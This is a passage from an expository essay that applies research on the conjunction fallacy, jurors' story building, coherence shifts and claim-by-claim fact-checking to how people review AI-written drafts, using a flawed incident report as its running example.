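Another of their experiments tested whether the causal link matters. The researchers asked students whether it was more probable that a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Most (58%) chose the second answer, but only 29% chose it when the researchers changed it so that an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. The separate probabilities were the same in both versions, but Mr G.'s age had no bearing on whether Mr F. had had a heart attack.

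### Did people misunderstand the question?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people who seem to commit the fallacy are sensibly answering a different question. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable. The mathematical answer doesn't depend on the description of Linda, so a listener who assumes the description is there for a reason may choose one of these other meanings.

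Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word "probability" in the Linda problem to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and feminists. None of the 20 students in one study committed the conjunction fallacy by giving the higher number to women who were both, and only 3 of 23 did in another. When a similar question mentioned the 200 women but asked for probabilities, 67% committed the fallacy. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about half of the usual gap between the two formats to people estimating frequencies but ranking probabilities, so the word "probability" isn't the only influence.

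This explanation works well for the Linda problem. It is less convincing for the forecasters, who dealt with probabilities professionally and answered on a percentage scale. Whether the cause is language or faulty reasoning, a reviewer who judges if a claim is plausible instead of if it is true will pass the same errors.

Some people might also take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* by repeating, with 1,032 people online, an experiment that Hertwig and Kahneman had designed together to settle their disagreement. Each group estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers", 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists".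 The effect persisted even when people were asked for a count and given the clearer wording.

The same participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so the effect did not appear. Perhaps they thought that being a Republican and being an artist seldom went together. Tversky and Kahneman had also found far fewer errors when the added detail strongly conflicted with the original statement.

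### Confirmation and noise

Another possibility is that people respond to how much the evidence raises the probability of the added detail. Philosophers call this increase "confirmation". Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggested that people who commit the fallacy often judge confirmation soundly but use it to answer a question about probability.

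Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, separated how probable an added detail is from how much the evidence raises its probability. One scenario described somebody with a degree in violin performance. Such a person very probably owns an umbrella, but the degree doesn't make this more likely. Giving music lessons is unusual in general, but the degree makes it much more likely. People committed the fallacy more often when the added detail was giving lessons than when it was owning an umbrella. This counts against theories in which a more probable detail always produces more errors.

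The best recent test found no support for the idea. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, had 80 people estimate probabilities for five scenarios and rate how strongly the evidence supported each added detail. The ratings were not significantly related to how often people committed the fallacy. But the researchers chose only details that had some support, so they did not test unsupported ones like the umbrella. The study therefore casts doubt on whether finer differences in confirmation matter, but does not undermine the original contrast between supported and unsupported details.

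Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, think people reason correctly but with random errors. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling a sample of episodes and counting those that fit, but has a small probability *d* of misclassifying each one. If the true probability is *P*, the average estimate is (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*. Rare events therefore seem more common than they are.

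Combinations are harder to classify than single events, so they have a higher error rate in the model. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05, and the event together with its usual cause has a probability of 0.045. The error rates that best fitted an experiment with coloured shapes were 5% for single events and 9% for combinations. At those rates, the average estimates are 0.095 for the event and 0.127 for the combination. Both are too high, and the combination gets the higher estimate even though it is less probable.

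The model explains why the fallacy is common for some pairs of events and rare for others. It also explains the results for Mr F. and Mr G., because a causal link brings the probability of the combination closer to that of the event alone. It can also account for a result that is hard to explain with the representativeness heuristic. In a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen, people committed the fallacy just as often when a statement combined a claim about Linda with one about a different person, although no single person could match or fail to match such a combination.

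The model fits the most extreme cases poorly. Costello and Watts simulated an earlier experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon, trying many probabilities for each combination to find a good match. The simulated fallacy rates were close to the real ones on average, but for the pair that misled the most people, the simulated rate was 66% and the real rate was 84%. The forecasters' estimates are also hard to explain with this model. With a 5% error rate, the average estimate for even the rarest event should be at least 5%. Roughly speaking, to produce estimates of 0.14% and 0.47%, the error rate would have to be far lower and then more than triple when the invasion was added. Crupi and Tentori (2016) also argue in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* that recent experiments contradict the model's account of the fallacy.

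Coherence itself might be the explanation, as *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence* (2019) proposes for both Linda-type and heart-attack-type cases. But psychologists have no generally accepted explanation, which *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* calls remarkable for such a well-known effect. More than one of these processes may well be at work.

### From ranking probabilities to missing errors

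No participant in these experiments had to find a false statement. Someone could commit the fallacy and still be excellent at catching errors, so applying the results to human reviewers requires a further argument.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check two of the report's claims and picks the two that seem least probable. "A routine configuration change brought down the service" might seem doubtful by itself, with a probability of 0.7. If the report adds "by halving a connection limit", the longer claim may seem to have a probability of 0.9, although it can't be more probable than the shorter one. The reviewer then checks other claims instead and misses the error.

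Tversky and Kahneman's experiments support the first step, in which the explanation moves a claim up the ranking. In one, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When that finding included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The researchers report that a motive helps most when it is reasonable but wouldn't have occurred to the reader anyway, which also describes the halved connection limit.

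The effect is probably stronger when the original claim is doubtful. Costello and Watts report that, in Fisk and Pidgeon's results, people committed the conjunction fallacy in an average of about 61% of cases when a likely event was paired with an unlikely one, but only about 37% when both events were likely. An explanation may therefore do the most harm when it leads a reviewer to accept a claim they would otherwise have questioned.

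Readers' own beliefs may also affect their estimates. PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people* (2021) describes a study in which stronger believers in conspiracies made more conjunction errors about coronavirus conspiracies, and more religious people made more about miraculous healings. These are correlations, but they suggest that reviewers should be especially careful with explanations that fit what they already believe.

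The second step, that an account goes unchecked because it seems probable, is reasonable but has less support. The closest evidence is Barton and Sanford's air-crash experiment, in which readers noticed the mistake about survivors less often when the scenario helped them choose a burial place. The experiment did not measure how probable readers thought anything was.

Detail can also help a reviewer. "Errors rose from 02:12" is easier to refute than "errors rose soon after the release", because a reviewer can check it against one line of the log. So reviewers may be less likely to check a detailed claim but more likely to refute it if they do, and detail could therefore raise or lower the hit rate.

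An experiment could test the whole argument by giving each reviewer one of three reports that contain the same false claim. One report would state the claim alone, another would add a cause, and the third would add an equally long detail with no causal connection. Reviewers would choose a few claims to check against the log. If the argument is right, they should choose the false claim least often when it comes with a cause. The reports would also need true claims that look doubtful, some with causes and some without, to measure whether explanations also make reviewers less likely to check true claims.

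### What reduces the fallacy

Small changes to a question can greatly change people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked students with no statistical training to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

| Form of the question | Committed the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating the share over 55 | 31% |
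| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

These students answered both questions, so they could notice that one group contained the other. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' study, participants also gave numbers out of 100, but each saw only one description of Linda, and the effect remained. Asking for counts seems to help people compare two versions of a claim, but it doesn't reliably correct an estimate of a single version.

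Statistical training also does little to help a reviewer who sees only one version of an account. When Tversky and Kahneman had graduate students with several statistics courses rate the two statements about Linda side by side, only 36% committed the fallacy. But when different people judged each statement, training made no difference.

A reviewer can set up the comparison by rewriting the claim without its explanation. For the incident report, the questions would be "In how many of 100 reports like this did errors begin at the stated time?" and "In how many did they begin then because of the release?" The second number can't be larger than the first. Answering the first question also makes the reviewer think about the time separately from the cause.

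Thinking aloud has had mixed results. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2025) found that it reduced adults' errors in judgements about people but not in a task with objective probabilities. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's study, thinking aloud alone made little difference (82% committed the fallacy, against 88% without it). But when students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, 59% committed the fallacy, and 27% did if they also thought aloud. Rating typicality first may have helped them see that probability was a different question.

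Estimating each claim separately gives the reviewer an upper limit for the whole account, which can't be more probable than its least probable claim. But the estimates may be too high if the reviewer makes them with the story in mind, and multiplying them doesn't correct this. If five independent claims each seem to have a probability of 0.95 but the correct figure is 0.85, the chance that all five are true is 0.44, not 0.77.

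Multiplying the probabilities of individual claims is also a poor way to decide whether to accept a long text. A text with 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, has only a 0.37 chance of being entirely true, but on average it contains just one false claim. A reviewer who rejected every text with a low product would reject almost all long ones, including many with no errors. The product is more useful for deciding how much checking a text needs. A result of 0.77 is a good reason to check the incident report, but if all five claims have the same probability, a reviewer can't tell from the result that the time should be checked first.

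## Weighing the evidence behind a whole account

Suppose the reviewer checks the incident report and finds evidence both for and against it. The service did recover when the team reverted the change. But the monitoring log shows errors from 02:02, and a customer complained at 02:05, five minutes before the release. The reviewer now has to use this conflicting evidence to make one decision about the whole account. Jurors have much the same task, and psychologists have studied closely how they do it.

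### How jurors build a story

In the 1980s the American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build a story from the evidence and choose the verdict that fits that story best, rather than giving each piece of evidence a weight and adding up the weights. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) divides this process, the story model, into three stages.

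Jurors start by building a story from the evidence, which often reaches them over several days, out of order and with gaps where no available witness saw a critical event. They connect the evidence into a chain of causes and intentions, and fill the gaps using what they know about similar events and what they expect a complete story to contain. If witnesses describe an insult and then a fatal fight, a juror may infer that the insult caused anger and the anger led to the fight, although nobody testified to any anger.

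At the end of the trial, the judge explains the law, and jurors try to remember each possible verdict as a list of requirements about who did what, in what state of mind and in what circumstances.

Finally, jurors match the story to a verdict. Self-defence may require that the defendant was unable to escape, so a juror whose story has him pinned against a wall must decide whether that counts as being unable to escape. If the story doesn't meet all of a crime's requirements beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror should find the defendant not guilty.

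Jurors' confidence depends on four tests, which *Jury decision making in excuse defense cases* (2015) calls "certainty principles". The table applies them to the incident report as it looks to someone who has read nothing else.

| Test | Question | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the evidence does the story explain? | All the evidence it mentions |
| Coherence | Is the story complete, consistent and plausible? | Yes |
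| Uniqueness | Is it the only coherent story? | It offers no other |
| Goodness of fit | Does it meet the requirements of the verdict? | It matches a familiar kind of failure, the bad release |

The report passes every test, although its explanation is wrong. It could hardly fail on coverage, because the model that wrote it also chose which evidence to mention. Only a reviewer who knew about the customer's complaint could count it against the report. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, warn that consistent, plausible stories sway jurors, who give too little weight to how credible the sources are and how well the evidence supports each conclusion.

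The theory came from interviews with people from jury pools about a real murder trial, reported in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986). The defendant, Johnson, had killed a man called Caldwell and claimed self-defence. The interviewees summarised the evidence as stories rather than, for example, as arguments for and against. People who chose different verdicts told different stories, but they understood the verdicts in much the same way and applied similar criteria, so their disagreement was about what had happened. Still, asking people to explain a decision may prompt them to tell a story that played no part in making it.

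Jurors seem to put less effort into matching the story to the law. In *What's the story?*, Hastie (2008) had 20 students think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative summary of the evidence, and only one fully considered all the legal requirements in the judge's instructions.

### The same evidence in a different order

In 1988 Pennington and Hastie tested whether people build stories without an interviewer's prompting. They turned the Johnson trial into 119 statements and gave participants a surprise memory test after they had reached a verdict. According to OnFiction, a blog about the psychology of fiction, people who had voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember more statements that had never appeared but followed from that story. People who had voted not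 guilty did the same with the defence's story. A reviewer who accepts the incident report might likewise falsely remember seeing 02:12 confirmed in the log.

Pennington and Hastie acknowledge that this doesn't prove that stories cause verdicts, because people could decide first and build a story afterwards to justify the decision. They therefore ran an experiment that varied how easily people could build each side's story. In it, 130 students listened to a summary of the trial with 50 sentences for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's evidence came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the trial. The table gives the percentage who voted guilty.

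| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the conviction rate by 15 or 28 percentage points, depending on the order of the defence's evidence. Doing the same for the defence lowered it by 19 or 32 points. When both sides used the same order, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution used story order and 31% when only the defence did. With only about 32 students in each condition, that gap is too wide to be chance, but the smaller differences could be.

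Everybody heard the same sentences, so differences in knowledge or trust can't explain the result. Fluency might, because evidence in story order is easier to follow as well as easier to fit together. In 1992 Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily people could build a story. This changed verdicts but not how well people remembered the evidence, which rules out better memory as the explanation. People may still have been persuaded by how easy the evidence was to understand.

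One result fits the theory poorly. Students were most confident in their verdict, whichever it was, when both sides presented their evidence in story order. The theory implies that they should have been less confident, because two good stories make each other less unique. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted the result, but they took it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters.

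### One judgement at the end, or many along the way

In two further experiments in 1992, Pennington and Hastie varied when people gave their judgements. When people judged only once, at the end of the case, the story model described their judgements better than Bayes's theorem or a simple running total did. When they judged after each block of evidence, they behaved as if they were moving a running estimate part of the way towards what the latest block suggested.

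One weakness of a running estimate is that it can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a juror starts with a 50% probability of guilt and moves 30% of the way towards each new item. An item that suggests 90% raises the estimate to 62%, and one that suggests 20% then lowers it to about 49%. In the opposite order, the estimate falls to 41% and then rises to about 56%. The later item counts for more, and here it decides which side of 50% the juror ends up on. Bayes's theorem doesn't have this problem, because multiplying by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order.

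*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) describes a 1998 experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson. People who rated the probability of guilt after each piece of evidence gave extra weight to the latest evidence, but those who gave only a final rating did so only if they had received background information.

Judging item by item may therefore reduce a story's influence, but it makes the order of the items matter more. The experiments describe how people judge, and don't show that either method makes their judgments more accurate.

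People don't build stories for every decision. In a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Pennington and Hastie suggest that a running adjustment describes judgment well when there are only a few independent items of evidence and people know in advance what they have to rate. They also expect experts to recognise familiar patterns without intermediate reasoning. An engineer who has read hundreds of incident reports may see "release, errors, revert, recovery" and immediately think of a bad release. The engineer is then more at risk from a draft that resembles a story they already know than from building a misleading story themselves.

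### When the conclusion changes the evidence

People can also reason backwards, from the conclusion to the evidence. A coherence shift is a change in how people rate single items of evidence, so that the items agree with the conclusion they are forming. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, measured such shifts with an invented lawsuit in which a software company, Quest, sued an investor called Smith for libel. Smith had posted a negative message about Quest on an electronic bulletin board, and Quest had gone bankrupt soon afterwards.

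The two sides disagreed on six points, including Smith's motive and whether the internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system. In the case materials, libel law covers newspapers but not telephone systems. Students first rated these arguments as separate questions about unrelated people and companies. Later they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −5 (entirely for Smith) to 5 (entirely for Quest).

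| | Before reading the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Students who decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Students who decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

The case was ambiguous enough to divide the 48 students in the main analysis 26 to 22, but three-quarters of them rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of all six points shifted toward their verdict, although a student could have decided the case on one persuasive argument alone. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, 2 were significantly positive before the case and 20 were afterwards. Both groups had started with mildly favourable views of comparing the internet to a newspaper and to a telephone system. Afterwards, students who decided for Quest thought the internet was like a newspaper and unlike a telephone system, and those who decided for Smith thought the reverse.

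The students might have shifted their ratings to justify a verdict they had already given. To test this, the researchers told some of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and collected their ratings while they waited. These ratings had already shifted about as far as they would by the end. The students had stated a preliminary leaning, so many may have half decided, but 6 of the 30 later changed their minds. In follow-up work, Simon and colleagues (2004) found shifts even when people only had to memorise or understand the case.

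Holyoak and Simon explain the shifts with a kind of computer model that the philosopher Paul Thagard had used to compare explanations. Each unit in a network represents a claim, with positive links between claims that support each other and negative links between claims that conflict. The links work in both directions, so evidence strengthens a conclusion and the conclusion strengthens the evidence. The program updates all the units repeatedly until the network settles, with one set of claims strongly active and its rivals suppressed.

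A much simpler calculation shows what two-way influence can do. Suppose the reviewer rates three items on a scale from −5 (strong evidence that the release was not to blame) to 5 (strong evidence that it was). The average is the reviewer's provisional conclusion. In each round, the calculation adds half of that average to every rating.

| Item | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
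| Service recovered after the revert | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| The change had halved a limit | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| A customer complained at 02:05 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

A slight leaning has become a fairly firm conclusion without any new evidence. The complaint now hardly matters, even though the report's explanation can't account for it. A reviewer in this position might decide that the customer's clock was wrong, with no reason to think so.

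Some reasoning from conclusions to evidence is legitimate. If three reliable logs show the first errors at 02:12, the reviewer should suspect the customer's clock. But the reviewer makes a mistake by counting the same evidence twice, once to reach the conclusion and again when the conclusion makes that evidence look stronger. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, regard this kind of reasoning as adaptive but easily biased when elements that are incorrect or given too much weight dominate the network. The false time in the incident report could be one such element, since accepting it makes the customer's complaint look like a mistake.

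### Strict standards and last words

Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, tested whether demanding stronger proof affects verdicts, since people who inflate the evidence for whatever they have come to believe might inflate it more to meet a higher standard. They compared two standards that American courts use: "preponderance of the evidence", the usual civil standard, which means more likely than not, and "beyond a reasonable doubt", the much stricter criminal standard. Conviction rates were lower under the stricter standard, and coherence shifts did not cancel the difference.

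But even very large changes in the probabilities stated in the evidence did not alter how often participants convicted. Taken at face value, a witness who is 80% sure offers odds of 4 to 1, and one who is 99% sure offers 99 to 1, yet a juror may treat both as "the witness recognised him". Telling reviewers to be strict may therefore make them approve fewer accounts without making them better at distinguishing strong evidence from weak.

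In work published as *Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments* (2020), Engel, Glöckner and Timme studied the order of evidence using a case about a theft from a company safe. In the second of their two experiments, 332 people saw each piece of evidence once. Some saw the incriminating evidence first, some saw the exonerating evidence first, and some saw the two mixed together. About half also had to say halfway through which way they were leaning. The table gives the rates for this half, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

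| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 58% |

People who saw the incriminating evidence first leaned most towards guilt at the halfway point but convicted least at the end, so the evidence they saw last had more influence. The results of the first experiment, with 221 people, were less clear. The order of the evidence affected how probable people thought guilt was, but its direct effect on verdicts was not significant.

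Coherence shifts appeared in both experiments, but they averaged only about half a point on an 11-point scale, compared with more than a point in the Quest case. They were about equally large whatever the order, so they don't explain why order mattered.

Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether it helps to go first or last. Engel and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which the side that went first had the advantage, and a 1972 experiment in which the side that went last had it in three of four conditions. The order of evidence can clearly change a decision, but nobody can yet reliably say in which direction.

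### From the jury to the finished draft

Unlike jurors, who have to build a story from conflicting evidence, a reviewer of AI output often starts with one finished story and has to look for evidence that conflicts with it. The closest legal parallel is a trial in which only the prosecution tells a story and the defence merely attacks it. Hastie reports that jurors in such cases build only one story, and that their confidence depends on how coherent it is and how well it fits the verdict. A weak rival story from the defence can even strengthen the prosecution's. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* likewise found that people who built a single story and ignored discrepant evidence tended to be very certain and to choose more extreme verdicts. That second finding is only a correlation, and people who are quick to feel certain may also be quick to stop looking.

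A finished draft also has the advantage of story order. The incident report runs from release to recovery, while the evidence against it is scattered across a log, a backup schedule and a customer's message. In a similar condition of Pennington and Hastie's experiment, with the prosecution's evidence in story order and the defence's in witness order, 78% of students voted guilty. This suggests that reviewers will give the draft more credit than they would give the same facts in a list.

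None of these experiments asked people to find a false statement, though. Story order presumably makes true accounts more persuasive too, so it may not affect how well reviewers tell true accounts from false ones.

Holyoak and Simon also designed their case to be ambiguous. People can easily change their minds about a stranger's motive or about whether the internet resembles a newspaper, but a log entry at 02:02 leaves less room for interpretation. Coherence shifts are probably a greater threat when a reviewer judges whether a cause is plausible or a source is reliable than when the reviewer compares a stated time with a log. Unlike jurors, many reviewers can also look for more evidence.

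### Checks that don't depend on a story

Some legal scholars think the story model leaves out much of what happens at a trial. Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, accepts that stories are unavoidable in court but argues that jurors don't reach verdicts through them alone. Prosecutors must disclose certain evidence, judges exclude some evidence and explain what each verdict requires, and appeal courts look for errors. These procedures don't depend on which side tells the better story, although a story can still weaken them.

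Griffin's main example is the trial of Mark Jensen, whom a Wisconsin jury convicted in 2008 of murdering his wife, Julie. Before she died of poisoning, she gave a neighbour a letter that named her husband as the "first suspect" if anything happened to her. The prosecution argued that she wrote it because she was afraid of him, while the defence argued that she was in despair over his affair and wrote it to frame him before killing herself. The letter fits both stories, but jurors called it the most important evidence, and one described it as a "clear road map" to conviction.

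An appeal court later accepted that the trial court might have been wrong to admit the letter, but held that any error was harmless. Coherence shifts make this kind of ruling harder to defend. Glöckner and Engel point out that courts may look only at whether the remaining evidence is enough to convict, even though the improper evidence may already have changed how the rest looked. Griffin similarly objects to telling jurors to disregard something they have heard, because doing so assumes that a piece of evidence exists in isolation.

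A reviewer who strikes out "Errors rose from 02:12" faces the same problem, because the false time may already have made the rest of the report more convincing. The reviewer should reconsider how strongly the recovery after the revert points to the release, especially since the backup finished at the same moment.

Griffin recommends telling jurors about such difficulties and framing the issues before they hear prejudicial information. A pilot study by Hastie and Pennington, which presented two mock trials to four judges, offers weak evidence that settling the questions early helps. The judges built stories too, but because they already knew the law, they looked from the start for evidence on the points that would decide the verdict. They also spent much more time than jurors on the credibility of sources. Four judges can't establish much, and judges differ from jurors in other ways. But reviewers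 could easily adopt the practice by writing down, before they read an incident report, what any account of a cause has to show, such as that the cause came before the effect.

### Rating, reordering and keeping a record

Rating each item of evidence before forming a conclusion doesn't prevent coherence shifts. Students in Holyoak and Simon's experiment rated the arguments before they read the case, and their ratings still changed afterward. They had first rated disguised versions of the arguments, so they may not have felt bound by those answers. Reviewers who knowingly rate the actual evidence might be more likely to keep their ratings, though the experiment didn't test this.

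Rating items one at a time can also hide a conflict between them. The release at 02:10 and the complaint at 02:05 are each unremarkable alone, but together they cast doubt on the report. A reviewer who rates items separately still needs to compare them afterwards.

There is more evidence that changing the order influences decisions, but not that it improves them. A reviewer could read a draft's claims out of sequence so that they are no longer in story order. But in Pennington and Hastie's experiment, witness order made both sides less persuasive, so this would probably reduce belief in true accounts too. Shuffling might be more useful with two reviewers who read the same evidence in different orders. If they reach different conclusions, the order may be responsible, and both conclusions need to be rechecked.

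Reading the log before the draft, as suggested earlier, may give the draft too much influence, because the latest evidence had the most influence in Engel and colleagues' experiments. The reviewer can offset this by returning to the notes from the log before deciding.

Written notes are also safer than memory. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to reproduce the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before they read the Quest case. Students who had decided for Smith remembered favouring Smith far more strongly than they had, with an average score of −1.32 instead of −0.30. For those who had decided for Quest, the average of the remembered ratings was almost exactly right. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, with only 18 students, but the researchers examined memory again in a third experiment and list this shift in memory among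 their main findings.

Somebody whose memory has drifted like this won't notice that their view of the evidence has changed. With a dated record of the earlier view, the reviewer can see the change and ask whether any new evidence justified it. In Engel and colleagues' experiments, stating a leaning halfway through had no significant effect on verdicts, which is some evidence that writing down an early view doesn't commit the reviewer to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a record helps reviewers catch more errors.

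Before opening the draft incident report, the reviewer might write, "The customer's complaint at 02:05 is strong evidence that errors began before the release." After reading the draft, the reviewer may feel that the customer probably got the time wrong. Rereading the note, the reviewer can see that the complaint looked like strong evidence earlier and that they have learned nothing about the customer's clock since. This doesn't settle who is right, but the reviewer can then look up when the support system received the message.

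## Checking claims one at a time against outside sources

A reviewer can check every statement in an incident report separately by copying it out, deciding which record would show whether it is true, and looking at that record. For example, the reviewer can look up when the support system received a customer's message without relying on the rest of the report.

Checking each claim separately helps because a story-consistent error seems credible when it fits the sentences around it. "Errors rose from 02:12" sounds right between a sentence about a release at 02:10 and an explanation of the time-outs. When the claim is copied onto a separate sheet of paper, 02:12 seems no more likely than 02:02 or 01:47, so the reviewer has to check the log.

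Working through a list of claims also changes which ones get checked. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. Participants often checked an answer when it conflicted with something they knew, and tended not to when it fitted. One admitted accepting information on an unfamiliar subject if it sounded plausible. Another looked up one quotation, found its two halves in the source, and didn't check the next two quotations. The study is too small to show how common these habits are, and it didn't test whether a list would have helped. But reviewers who check only when something seems wrong will mostly find errors that conflict with what they know, whereas reviewers working through a list also check the sentences that read smoothly.

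### Turning sentences into checkable claims

Professional fact-checkers work in nine stages, according to *SoK*, a review of formal methods in fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026). Four of these stages match a reviewer's job: writing the claim in checkable form, gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and justifying it.

A sentence may contain several claims, so the reviewer first has to split it. Reviewers can also use the instructions that researchers write for language models. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to separate two statements joined by "and" if one could be true and the other false, to keep every date, quantity, name and negation, and to add nothing. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to treat a reported opinion as a claim about who held it. For example, "Critics described the movie as thrilling" is true if the critics said so, whether or not other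 viewers agree.

Each claim must then make sense on its own. In "Reverting it at 02:40 restored service", the reviewer should replace "it" with "the configuration released at 02:10". Kekatos and colleagues point out that replacing words like "it" isn't enough, because a checkable claim must also specify details such as the period and the measure.

"Errors rose from 02:12" is too loose, because the log does show errors at that time. A better version would be "The error rate first went above its normal range that night at 02:12", which the entry for 02:02 contradicts. None of the 121 works that Kekatos and colleagues reviewed formally specifies how to do this rewriting. Reviewers have to use their judgement, and one who already believes the story may word a claim so that it passes.

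### Choosing evidence and recording the verdict

The evidence should come from somewhere other than the draft. If a colleague read the draft and then wrote "errors since 02:12" in the team's chat, that message only repeats the draft. The best record is usually the one closest to the event.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The team released a new configuration at 02:10. | Release record | Supported |
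| The error rate first went above normal at 02:12. | Monitoring log | Contradicted (02:02) |
| The new configuration halved a connection limit. | Old and new configurations | Supported |
| Requests timed out during the failure. | Server log | Supported |
| The team reverted the configuration at 02:40. | Release record | Supported |
| Service recovered at 02:40. | Monitoring log | Supported |

One line of the log exposes the false claim, and the reviewer needs no theory of what caused the failure to find it.

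Some claims will have no usable evidence either way, and the instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* include a third label for them, "not enough information". How a reviewer treats these claims can greatly affect the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. For example, in a text with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, a checker might find support for 80 of the true claims, contradict 6 of the false ones and find nothing on the other 14. Flagging only the contradicted claims gives a hit rate of 60% and no false alarms. Flagging the 14 as well raises the hit rate to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 11%. Either policy can be sensible, but readers of the review need to know which claims nobody could check.

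A verdict given without its evidence is also hard for anyone else to check. Kekatos and colleagues want checkers to record which document they based the verdict on and what would have changed it. For the false time, a sufficient note would be "Monitoring log: error rate first above normal at 02:02; an entry of 02:12 would have supported the claim."

### Programs that check claims

Automated systems follow much the same procedure. FActScore (2023) splits a biography into "atomic facts", or single pieces of information, and calculates the share that a source supports. SAFE (2024) extended this method to other subjects and added steps that rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that can be verified and uses neighbouring sentences to interpret them. FastFact and VeriFastScore (2025) made the process more efficient.

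Splitting sentences into claims remains a weak point. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, describe programs that produce pieces that are too small, change the sentence's meaning or lack the context needed to check them. Their own system keeps the full sentence available throughout, and checks simple sentences whole and complicated ones connection by connection. If it can't settle a connection, it writes a fuller claim about that part and searches again. They tested it on 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses and on two specialist collections, and across five underlying models it had the best average score of the systems they compared.

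The accuracy of such programs depends heavily on the set-up. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one base model with each of five published methods for making models more factual, then used VeriScore to assess the resulting models' long answers. Changing the source of evidence or the language model acting as judge affected the results more than any of the training methods did. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is reported with both the evidence source and the judge model.

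Amatya and colleagues found that the programs also counted supported claims that had nothing to do with the question, and that removing these claims lowered the share supported by 4 to 15 percentage points. A metric that ignores refusals can also inflate scores, as it did for one model that declined to answer most questions on a test of short facts.

A single percentage also rises when a draft adds true details, even if its errors remain. Five of the incident report's six claims are supported, which is 83%. With 14 more true details, such as server names and the time zone, the report would have scored 95%, and the same false time would still have pointed engineers to the wrong cause. The reviewer needs a list of the failed claims, starting with those the conclusion depends on.

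### When every statement is true

A small rewrite gets the incident report through all of these checks:

> At 02:10, the team released a new configuration that halved a connection limit. Requests timed out. The team reverted the configuration at 02:40, and service recovered.

Every sentence is true, but most readers will conclude that the release started the failure. The report no longer includes the time the errors began, and it omits the backup.

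*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not the individual statements are true. The annotators for *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a test of how well models detect fraudulent reporting, marked passages as misleading if they left out important context. For example, a company might credit its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it had booked revenue too early. *Beware of deception* (2023) calls a partly true statement a half-truth if it intentionally omits details that would change its meaning. A language model may omit such details only because nobody gave it the information, but the omission still misleads the reader.

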